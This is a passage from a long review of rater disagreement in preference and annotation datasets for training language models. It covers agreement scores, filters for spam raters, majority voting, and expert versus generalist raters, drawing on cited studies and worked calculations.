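In *Diverging Preferences*, Michael Zhang and his co-authors examined MultiPref and the unfiltered ratings of HelpSteer2. Four raters judged each MultiPref comparison, and each could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response separately, so the researchers inferred preferences from the difference between two responses' helpfulness scores. They counted a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

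A comparison counted as diverging if its raters preferred different responses, unless every answer was a tie or a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's diverged. Raters had significant preferences for opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons.

Occasional mistakes can cause many disagreements. If four raters share every preference and each makes a mistake 10% of the time, at least one of them will differ from the others on 34% of comparisons. But mistakes at that rate would still leave kappa at 0.64, and the weighted kappa was only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Raters with the same preferences would each have to make mistakes on roughly a quarter of MultiPref's comparisons to produce a kappa that low, so either the raters were very careless or many of them had different preferences.

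The researchers studied 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. A comparison could have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Which reasonable reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
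| Format | When to use lists and headings, and how to arrange them | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
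| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a fault in a response matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

One HelpSteer2 prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described itself as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. A MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person.

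The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than raters' mistakes. The table makes this plausible but does not prove it, because none of its ten causes covers raters who failed to read the responses. Two responses nearly always differ in length or layout, so someone looking for a cause can attribute even a random click to taste. The audit shows that attentive people could reasonably have disagreed about most of these comparisons, but not how many of the raters were attentive.

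The "errors" in the last row are faults in the responses, such as false claims or garbled text. Some raters may have overlooked a fault that others caught, which is a failure of care or knowledge. Others may have seen it and thought it minor. When only one rater notices a false claim, that rater disagrees with the majority, and the correct judgement lowers his or her agreement score.

The percentages are approximate. To test the list of causes, three of the researchers independently coded 50 further comparisons from each dataset. Their kappa, which required the whole set of causes to match, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Their alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Under Appen's guide, the HelpSteer2 result would require revising the guidelines and relabeling the sample, even though the coders were experts applying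 categories they had helped to write.

### The same raters, asked in two ways

If some comparisons are inherently contested, raters should disagree about them however the buyer words the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 comparisons from Anthropic's early data, with 33 computer science students as raters. Two students judged each comparison in two formats. In one, they scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and in the other, they chose the better response or neither, and said how much better it was. The researchers left "quality" undefined so that students would interpret it for themselves.

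Overall agreement was similar in both formats. The two students' verdicts (A, B or neither) matched on 54% of comparisons when the researchers derived them from separate scores, and on 59% when the students chose directly. This gives little support to the common belief that people compare responses more reliably than they score them.

The comparisons that divided the students, however, mostly differed between the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart on a five-point scale. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no items shared) to 1 (the same items). Unrelated sets of these sizes would overlap by roughly 0.10 to 0.15. A student's own verdicts in the two formats matched 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students' verdicts matched when they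 chose directly.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on how the task is set up than on the item. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because nobody answered twice in the same format. Some students may have had no settled preference and would have changed their answers even if the question had stayed the same. Two raters are also too few to identify a contested item reliably. If a large pool would divide evenly on an item, two people drawn from it will agree half the time, so the same item can easily look ambiguous in one format and clear in the other.

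The study does show that a buyer should not expect separate scores and direct choices to reveal the same disagreements. This difference also makes the audit's 39% and 24% harder to compare, because MultiPref's raters compared responses directly and HelpSteer2's did not.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also varied the raters, but by replacing people with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The items two models disagreed on had an overlap of less than 0.07 with the items the students disagreed on. This is a reason not to use small models to predict where people will disagree. The result doesn't show how groups of people differ, since all the students were taking the same course.

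Training by a vendor may also change how raters use a scale. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that overall preferences were most often near "better" on one side or the other when Scale AI managed the raters, but clustered around zero for the multilingual comparisons, which the company Translated managed. They suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgements, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. If training is the reason, a rater who moved between the two vendors could look like an outlier without changing their mind about which response was better.

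### Asking for an opinion or for the application of a rule

A buyer needs to know what the raters were supposed to report before interpreting an agreement score. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of annotation task. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, much as they would in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one standard, which the buyer has written down in guidelines. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs the first, and a social media company enforcing its content policy needs the second. They do not consider either approach better in general, but they criticize projects that never choose between them and so end up with labels that reflect neither a range of opinion nor a consistent rule.

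Under prescriptive annotation, a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, so agreement is a useful but noisy measure of quality. Under descriptive annotation, agreement can at best measure how subjective the task is. It cannot measure a rater's performance, because a rater who honestly reports an unusual opinion has done what the buyer asked.

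Röttger and colleagues showed how much instructions matter by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters in the United Kingdom. They chose only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one over whether the post was hateful.

| Question put to the group | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
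| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (one-sentence definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, even though the posts had divided people before. The prevalence problem does not explain the difference in kappa, because the agreement expected by chance was about 70% in every group.

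The one-sentence definition is more informative for preference work. It defined hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members. Raters given this definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. People given a brief definition apparently relied on their own judgement, and an instruction to pick the "more helpful" response is even less specific than that definition.

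Preference projects use both approaches. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India were told to follow their own opinions, not an external rubric. Removing any of them for disagreeing with the others would make no sense. Wang and colleagues mixed the two approaches for HelpSteer3-Preference. They told raters to penalise a response in the wrong language, and to check whether code had enough comments and followed established style. Raters then combined such points into one overall preference, which left more room for personal judgement.

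### The defence from a fixed standard

Developers who score raters by agreement can reply that they pay raters to apply the developer's decision about how the model should behave, not to report their own preferences. A rater who enjoys long answers can still learn that the developer wants short ones, just as a content moderator can enforce a policy they disagree with. A rater who keeps choosing long answers has misunderstood the standard or is ignoring it, and deserves a low score.

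Labelbox argues that a well-run preference annotation project should produce consistent labels, because the labelling instructions capture the model creator's point of view and imply criteria for rating.

Agreement with consensus is a fair test when the instructions settle the comparison. Suppose they require a response in the user's language, the user writes in Korean, and only one of the two responses is in Korean. A rater then has a clear reason to mark the other response down, and one who repeatedly ignores the rule is doing the job badly, whatever their background. Scoring raters on such items does not penalise unusual tastes, because raters can answer correctly without sharing the majority's taste.

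Agreement also tends to be higher on questions with defined criteria. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and answers for safety training, raters checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and then labelled it safe or unsafe. They agreed on 81.7% of these labels. When they ranked answers to the same question, agreement was 62.4% on which was more helpful and 60.9% on which was less harmful. The low agreement on harmlessness suggests that a list of harms is not enough to decide which of two answers is less harmful, especially when both are safe. Labelling and ranking are different tasks, though, so the defined categories may not be the only reason for the gap.

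The defence weakens when the instructions say only "helpful" or "better", because raters then have to supply part of the standard themselves. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, explain why using the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgements, which are supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which are not. They argue that many preference labels, perhaps most, are non-basic. In their examples, a doctor may need a different answer to a medical question than a patient, and good advice on etiquette varies from place to place. If the prompt does not say who is asking or where they live, each rater has to guess.

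Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 paired examples in which changing the criterion reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay includes verified facts about nutrition and history under one criterion, and considers the economic impact on the food industry under the other. A rater told only to choose the better essay must also decide what matters in an essay, so two raters can disagree without either having misunderstood the task.

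The necklace comparison from the audit shows how much a more precise instruction can help. Told to choose the more helpful response, a rater who likes detail picks the 356-word list and one who wants a quick reply picks the 53-word answer. Suppose the developer adds a rule that when two responses give the same advice, the shorter one wins. Raters who think both responses amount to "it depends on the person" must now choose the short one, even if they like long answers. But another rater can reasonably say that a list of factors to consider is additional advice, so the rule does not apply. The raters now disagree about what counts as the same advice instead of about length.

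The developer could keep adding rules. Pitis and colleagues describe the extreme case, an instruction that states which response is preferred. Predicting the preference is then trivial, and all the difficulty lies in writing the instruction. Even a much less extreme rule, such as "choose the response with fewer words", would produce nearly perfect agreement, and a program could apply it without any raters.

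Some causes of disagreement in the audit are easier to address with rules than others. A developer can adopt and teach a policy on refusals, and write useful rules about length and format. It would be much harder to write a rule for deciding which of two poems about a goldfish is better.

Partial rules can still protect minority raters. In the example panel, suppose the developer writes rules that settle half of the contested comparisons, and both groups follow them as consistently as they report their own preferences. Group B's members now match the consensus on 85% of the items 90% of the time, and on the other 15% only when they slip:

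0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78

Under a single check after 10 items with Toloka's 65% cut-off, their chance of a ban falls from 46% to 16%, while group A's stays at about 1%. If the rules settled every contested comparison, the two groups would have the same score.

Even if we accept the defence's premises, low agreement is a reason to check the instructions before removing any rater. Labelbox recommends responding to low agreement with clearer guidelines, more rigorous training, concrete examples of difficult cases and sessions in which raters align their understanding. A buyer can then look at the items on which a rater lost points. The score is fair if the written rules clearly decided those items. But if the rater mostly lost points on items the rules didn't cover, the developer had not communicated the standard it was using the score to enforce.

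### When agreement tracks accuracy

An experiment on AI debate gives direct evidence that agreement scores can identify good raters when questions have correct answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people judged arguments between language models about the plot of a science fiction story. The judges had to decide which of two answers was correct without reading the story. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer.

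The researchers wanted to select good judges without using the correct answers, because their project was about supervising models when nobody knows the correct answers. They recruited 30 people and gave them a week of practice on 24 easier questions, showing them the correct answer each time. The judges then spent a week on 24 harder questions without seeing the answers. The researchers removed the quarter of judges who agreed least with the consensus, along with everyone whose written explanations they had rated as low quality, which left 21 judges. When the researchers later checked the judges against the correct answers, ranking them by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement.

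A short calculation shows why. Suppose a judge is right with probability θ, the other judges are each right with probability a, and everyone errs independently. With two possible answers, the chance that the judge matches another judge is

P(match) = θ × a + (1 - θ) × (1 - a) = (1 - a) + θ × (2a - 1)

A more accurate judge matches the other judges more often, as long as the others are right more than half the time. If the others are right 80% of the time, a judge who is right 90% of the time matches each of them on 74% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time matches on 56%. As the others' accuracy falls toward 50%, the gap in agreement between good and bad judges disappears. Below 50%, the least accurate judges have the highest agreement.

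Khan and colleagues had good conditions for scoring judges by agreement with consensus. The judges they selected later answered 88% of questions correctly after debates and 78% after consultancies. If the consensus during the selection week was right on nearly every question, ranking judges by agreement would have given much the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

The researchers had also selected the questions for clear answers. They used only those that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. Fewer than half of the readers under time pressure had answered each question correctly, so the questions were hard but not contested. For preference labels, a mathematics problem with one faulty solution comes close to these conditions, but the goldfish poems do not, because there is no θ to estimate.

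## What agreement filters and majority votes remove

On contested comparisons, unlike the questions in the debate experiment, a low agreement score may only mean that a rater holds an uncommon view.

Such views can disappear from a dataset in three ways. A buyer can remove a rater, which deletes all of that person's answers, including undisputed ones. A buyer can keep the rater but take a majority vote, which overrides the rater only where most others disagree. Or the buyer may never have recruited anyone who holds them.

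In the example panel, an average of 26% of the ten votes on a contested comparison go to the response group B prefers. If the buyer removes group B's two members, the figure drops to 10%, and all of those votes are slips by group A. If the buyer keeps them but stores only the winner, group B's preference almost never appears in the label, though anyone with the individual votes can still recover it. If the buyer had recruited only from group A, the votes would look the same as they do after the removal, and nobody could tell that a second group existed.

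### Filters tested on known spam raters

To learn whom a filter removes, researchers need data in which someone has already identified the spam raters by other means and kept their answers. Such data are rare, and Fleisig and colleagues could use only two of the 22 datasets they considered. For most of the others, the creators had no record of who the spam raters were or had lost those raters' answers.

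The first dataset, DICES-350, contains safety judgements of conversations with a chatbot. All 123 raters judged the same 350 conversations on a three-point scale, and the dataset's creators had marked 19 of the raters as spam raters. The second is a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a crowdsourcing site, about their experiences there. Its 207 respondents, 40 of them marked as spam, each answered 16 questions on a seven-point scale.

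The researchers ranked the raters in each dataset by MACE's estimate of competence, by CrowdTruth's worker quality score, by mean kappa with the other raters, and at random for comparison. They then removed more and more raters from the bottom of each ranking.

The first test measured how accurately each filter separated spam raters from genuine ones. Removing nobody is 85% accurate on DICES-350 and 81% accurate on the survey, because most raters are genuine. Removing a spam rater raises accuracy by the same amount that removing a genuine rater lowers it, so a filter beats removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spam raters.

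On the survey, no method achieved this at any cut-off. On DICES-350, MACE and mean kappa did when they removed fewer than 10% of the raters, but CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing no one. The best results came from removing only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters. That leaves most of the spam in place, since 4% of the DICES-350 raters is five people and 19 of the raters were spam.

Fleisig and colleagues also measured how the filters changed the labels. Entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer to an item and rises as answers spread across the options, generally fell as the filters removed more raters, and it fell fastest under CrowdTruth. Removing people who click at random would also reduce entropy, so lower entropy is not harmful in itself. A better test is the distance between the average rating after filtering and that of the genuine raters. A perfect filter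 would reduce this distance to zero, but every method eventually increased it. On the survey, the distance changed little until a filter had removed about 5% of the raters, then grew. On DICES-350, it grew fastest under CrowdTruth.

The researchers advise removing fewer than 5% of raters based on their labels alone. They suggest that buyers also use other evidence, such as the time a rater spends on each task and test questions with verifiable answers. The right limit depends on how much spam a pool contains and what kind. But Toloka's 65% rule would probably remove more than 5% of raters, since a single check would remove about one in ten members of the example panel, which has no spam raters.

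### Why fixed answers escape

The filters performed poorly partly because real spam raters did not behave as the filters assume. Most had answer patterns within the normal range for genuine raters. The minority who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, so their answers were less random than those of careful raters.

Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spam raters with simulated ones. When these raters answered at random, all three filters detected them well. When they always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and mean kappa did worse on both datasets than removing nobody.

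A short calculation shows why plain agreement fails here. Let p_k be the share of careful raters who choose option k on some item, and p_max the share who choose the commonest option. Someone who always gives that option matches a careful rater with probability p_max, while two careful raters match each other with probability

Σ p_k² ≤ p_max

If careful raters split 60%, 25% and 15% over three options, the fixed answer matches them 60% of the time, but any two of them agree only about 45% of the time. The fixed answer's advantage grows as an item divides people more.

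Correcting for chance ought to help, because a rater who always gives the same answer has a kappa of zero with any rater whose answers vary. It may have failed here because the simulated raters all gave the same answer and so agreed perfectly with one another. MACE can model raters who always give one answer, and it identified every such rater on DICES-350. On the survey it did as badly as the other methods, because most questions had the same most common answer and a rater who always gave it appeared reliable.

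Shuffling which response appears on the left prevents the simplest version of this trick, since a rater who always clicks on the left will match others only half the time. A rater who always picks the longer response is harder to catch. If group A prefers the longer response on 70% of the example panel's comparisons, this rater will match the consensus 70% of the time without reading anything, compared with 66% for a careful member of group B.

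One limit of the experiment is that neither of its two datasets contains preference pairs. Another is that every rater answered every question, so the filters had far more answers to compare than they would with the usual one to five raters per question. The spam labels came from the datasets' own checks, which combined attention tests, data such as timing, and the answers themselves. Fleisig and colleagues warn that some of those labels may be wrong. If the checks marked an honest dissenter as a spammer, a filter that removed the same person would have been scored as correct. The experiment also measured the range of opinion that the filters removed, but not the backgrounds of the people who held those opinions.

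### Whose answers the majority label matches

Removing raters can also change the majority verdict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a filter that removed raters for being inconsistent with themselves rather than with others. With few raters per prompt, the filter reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on whether the content was harmful.

Even a buyer who removes no raters usually reduces their votes to one label. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, used kappa to measure how well each rater's answers matched the majority label in datasets on hate speech, sentiment and six emotions.

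For joy, the majority label matched most raters about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. For sentiment, where raters in effect judged whether a text was positive, more than 450 of 1,481 raters had similarly low agreement. The researchers counted these raters without removing them, but a buyer who removed everyone below 0.3 would have lost about a third of each pool.

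Some of the low scores probably exaggerate the disagreement. Disgust is a rare label, so the prevalence problem may have lowered its kappas. The sentiment raters averaged 40 answers each, so their individual scores are imprecise. Prabhakaran and colleagues also acknowledge that some raters may have worked carelessly or misunderstood the task.

In the sentiment data, White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, compared with 0.37 for Black raters. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

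A small gap in average scores can matter when a buyer applies a cut-off. If the scores in each group were normally distributed, a minimum score of 0.3 would remove about 32% of the White raters and 40% of the Black raters. A majority vote keeps every rater, so the gap's only effect is that the final labels match Black raters' answers slightly less well than White raters'.

### Dissent or mistake

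Agreement scores do not show whether the outvoted answers had merit. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) studied two datasets of social media posts labelled for sexism. They compared the majority label with the label the fewest raters chose and, for one dataset, with an expert's decision.

The dataset with expert decisions divides sexism into 11 types. Five of them, including backhanded compliments and condescending explanations, are harder to recognise than open insults. These five accounted for 26.1% of the least-chosen labels, 10.9% of the majority labels and 12.0% of the expert labels. The method produces some of this gap, because a rare label will often appear among the least-chosen answers even when raters pick it by mistake.

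The researchers therefore had an expert review 100 disputed posts from each dataset. A disagreement counted as valid if someone could explain and justify the minority's answer. By this generous standard, the expert found valid disagreements in 76% of the sample from the dataset with 11 types and 69% of the other, which still leaves a substantial share of errors. In the first dataset, most of the valid disagreements arose because a post fitted several types and raters could choose only one. Letting them choose two might have removed the conflict, so these outvoted answers contained useful information but did not necessarily express a minority's values.

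Adopting the minority's labels would not be a good remedy. In the second dataset, where the final label is either sexist or not sexist, 31.5% of the test posts were sexist according to the majority labels and 34.3% according to the least-chosen labels. Pandya and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each set of labels, and the gap grew from about 3 points to about 20. The model trained on the majority labels classified 28.3% of posts as sexist, and the one trained on the least-chosen labels classified 48.6% as sexist.

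Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for signs of genuine dissent in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and disagreed on nearly half the posts. In 42.6% of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, raters disagreed only on whether the post was hateful or offensive. The researchers suggest that people differ on where offence becomes hatred.

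Their best evidence comes from the words that raters highlighted to justify their labels. On a scale where 1 means identical selections, the highlighted words overlapped by an average of 0.59 when two raters labeled one of these posts differently, and 0.57 when they chose the same label. Raters who disagreed had apparently noticed the same words, so inattention is a less likely explanation, but one of them could still have misunderstood the definition of hate speech. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three raters per post they cannot distinguish a genuine dissenter from someone who misread the post.

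A buyer can learn little from a single two-to-one vote in the example panel. If each comparison goes to three randomly chosen members, all three will have reported their own group's preference in only about 31% of the two-to-one votes. In the rest, at least one rater made a mistake. The votes look the same in both cases, so the buyer needs each rater's record over many items to tell them apart.

Majority voting also removes the raters' doubt from the training labels. A classifier that Muhumuza and colleagues trained on HateXplain's majority labels matched the majority on 80% of the unanimous test posts but only 58% of the disputed ones. Some drop was inevitable, since three other raters might have voted differently on the disputed posts. But when the classifier was wrong about posts that were borderline between hateful and offensive, it still gave its answer an average probability of 0.71.

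### How common the practice is, and who is missing

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They describe majority voting as the standard way to resolve disagreement, and argue that it silences minorities on subjective tasks. Their review supports the claim that majority voting is common, but they do not count how many of the papers used it.

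Incomplete reporting makes an exact figure hard to get. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers reported where the raters came from for 90.4% of the tasks, but mentioned rater training for only 18.7%. They also often omitted agreement values and how the researchers settled disagreements, so researchers who didn't report filtering their raters may still have done so.

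The review has more evidence on people who are never recruited. Of its 346 papers, 72.8% focused on the Global North and 10.1% on the Global South. These figures count studies rather than raters, but they suggest where researchers usually look. Munir and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks are unusable. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, where a narrow choice of respondents can bias the result. A buyer cannot correct this bias by raising the overlap or changing the voting rule, because every extra vote comes from the same pool.

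Minority judgements can also disappear before any filter runs. Munir and colleagues cite research on workers in the Global South who fear they won't be paid, so they give the answer they think the buyer wants instead of their own. Raters have the same incentive if they can lose their work over a low agreement score. If the two members of group B learned to imitate group A, they would keep their jobs, and even the full table of pairwise kappas would show only one group.

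### The missing test on preference data

No public study has removed raters for low agreement from a set of preference pairs, trained a language model on the rest, and compared it with a model trained on everyone's labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* calls the effect of its own filter on reward models an open question. The earlier experiments on agreed and contested comparisons dropped comparisons rather than raters. Fleisig and colleagues considered two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but excluded them because neither identifies its spam raters. Developers may have run such tests privately. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists removing raters who give too many unexpected answers as one of the choices developers face, and finds that technical reports often don't explain such choices.

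The closest public experiment is reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters per response. The researchers then used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models with DPO, handling disagreement among raters in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers.

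| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Every rating | -0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | -0.229 |
| Majority rating | -0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | -0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | -0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote did. Keeping only unanimous ratings may have done poorly because it left too little data, since raters disagreed on 85% of the responses. The amount of data does not explain all the differences, though, because averaging, like a majority vote, leaves one rating per response and did nearly as well as keeping them all. These results are evidence against outvoting raters and against dropping disputed items. They do not test removing raters, because Ali and colleagues kept the same raters throughout. The raters also scored single responses instead of choosing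 between two. A less toxic model may not represent minority raters any better.

In the same study, models trained on women's ratings gave less toxic answers than models trained on men's. Models trained on ratings from liberal or White participants scored higher for emotional awareness than models trained on ratings from conservative or Black participants. The differences were between 3 and 5 percentage points. These results show that recruiting different raters changes the model, but they don't establish which group's ratings made it better, because GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may match some groups' judgments more closely than others'.

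## Expert and culturally specific judgements

A rater who notices a factual error in a response is right, no matter how many others prefer that response. Specialists are therefore the clearest example of raters whom an agreement score can penalise for good work. Disagreements between raters from different countries or social groups are harder to judge, because there is often no independent way to check whose judgement is better.

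### An expert among generalists

Suppose a pool of general raters includes one expert. In 10% of the comparisons, the more appealing response contains an error that only the expert notices. The expert picks the better response 95% of the time on every kind of item. The generalists do equally well on the other 90% of items, but they pick the flawed response 95% of the time when it contains a hidden error. The expert therefore agrees with the majority's choice on

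0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

of the items. The same sum gives the generalists' accuracy.

| Rater | Picks the better response | Agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 95% | 86% |
| Generalist | 86% | 95% |

Toloka's 65% cut-off, checked once after 10 items, is lenient enough that it would ban the expert only about 4% of the time. But a buyer who required 90% agreement over 100 items would reject the expert about 84% of the time and a generalist about 1% of the time. A latent-truth model would also underrate the expert, though less visibly. The one-coin model would give the expert's vote a weight of 1.82 and each generalist's vote a weight of 2.94.

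Keeping the expert would not fix the labels either. If four generalists and the expert vote on a comparison with a hidden error, the flawed response wins about 99% of the time. In the debate experiment, agreement identified good judges because the other judges were usually right. The generalists are also right on most items, but not on the ones where the expert disagrees with them.

If another specialist has checked the gold items, they can show the expert's skill. On gold items with hidden errors, the expert would score 95% and the generalists 5%. If the buyer used consensus winners as gold items instead, the expert would score 5% and the generalists 95%.

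### What general raters miss

The closest real test of the example used answers from GPT-3, a much weaker model than current ones. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians sorted the model's answers to patients' questions by accuracy. Lay participants, who did not know where the answers came from, called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the answers written by doctors. The participants judged one answer at a time, so the study does not show how often they would prefer an inaccurate answer to an accurate one.

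Physicians who knew which answers came from the model were biased against them, rating them as less accurate than doctors' answers, while six other physicians who did not know saw no significant difference. Buyers who use experts should therefore hide the source of each response from them.

Raters can miss a fault because it is pleasant to read. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbot replies to people describing their troubles, looking for endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's view of what went wrong or who is to blame. Two raters from a professional counselling programme agreed on 30 instances, and a majority vote of lay raters caught 18 of them. The lay raters also found replies written in the role of a friend about as helpful as replies written in the role of a therapist (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4), although the friend's replies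 contained more endorsement.

A reward model trained on those helpfulness ratings would probably do little to discourage endorsement. That may not be a mistake, since Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone really has treated the user unfairly. The trained raters also found endorsement difficult to judge, with a weighted kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for how soothing a reply was.

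General raters and experts can differ so much that whether a rater looks competent depends on which group is the reference. SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries, has separate ratings from experts and crowdworkers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports that one language model's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared the crowdworkers' median rating with the experts' ratings and found agreement (alpha) of 0.02 for coherence and -0.35 for consistency with the source text.

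If a buyer had used the crowd's median as the consensus, the experts would have looked like poor raters. The crowd's lack of expertise may not fully explain its disagreement with the experts, though. The crowd barely distinguished between the four qualities it rated, which could also be a result of careless work.

### How far specialists agree with each other

Specialists often agree closely on narrow questions. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians judged whether a chatbot had appropriately refused a simulated patient's request, and their kappa was 0.895. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, three physicians rated the accuracy of answers, and their intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.852. An ICC measures the reliability of numerical ratings and is close to 1 when raters give each item nearly the same score.

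Measured agreement can be much lower on broader questions. When clinicians rated answers to emergency questions in *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, the ICC was 0.021 for completeness and -0.175 for empathy and professionalism. However, those clinicians approved of most answers, while the rare-disease answers ranged from excellent to poor, so the prevalence problem probably exaggerates the gap between the two studies.

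Lawyers show a similar pattern. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 answers to law exam questions. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of only 0.49, which suggests they ranked the answers more similarly than they scored them. Asking them to compare answers might remove some of that disagreement. Dividing an answer into separate points can also reduce it. When *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) did this, agreement on correctness rose by 11%, but agreement on relevance stayed low.

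Legal education has dealt with this problem for much longer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for one professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. Under German law, an examiner must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued for it consistently. A gold item that accepts only one of several defensible answers would not meet that standard.

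Mental health provides the strongest evidence that experts can disagree for principled reasons. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and was lowest for how clearly a response conveyed the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 on this quality because they wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

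A developer could settle this part of the disagreement by deciding whether the reminder is compulsory, although Jafari and colleagues call the disagreement irreducible. Some of the rest arose because one psychiatrist rated more generously overall, which would have mattered less if the psychiatrists had compared pairs of responses. It would be harder to write a rule for their different priorities. One first considered possible harm, another whether a reply would encourage the person to seek help, and the third whether it suited the user's culture.

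An agreement score would not be a good way to choose among the psychiatrists. The psychiatrist who looked first for harm was the outlier in average ratings. Discarding contested items would also be risky, because the psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal thoughts than about responses concerning ADHD.

Long answers give experts even more to weigh. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five people with advanced degrees to rank research reports written by AI systems. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of comparisons. In most disagreements, one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. One expert mostly preferred reports that covered the expected points and stayed relevant, while another cared more about whether citations supported the claims.

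### Whether a separate expert pool solves the problem

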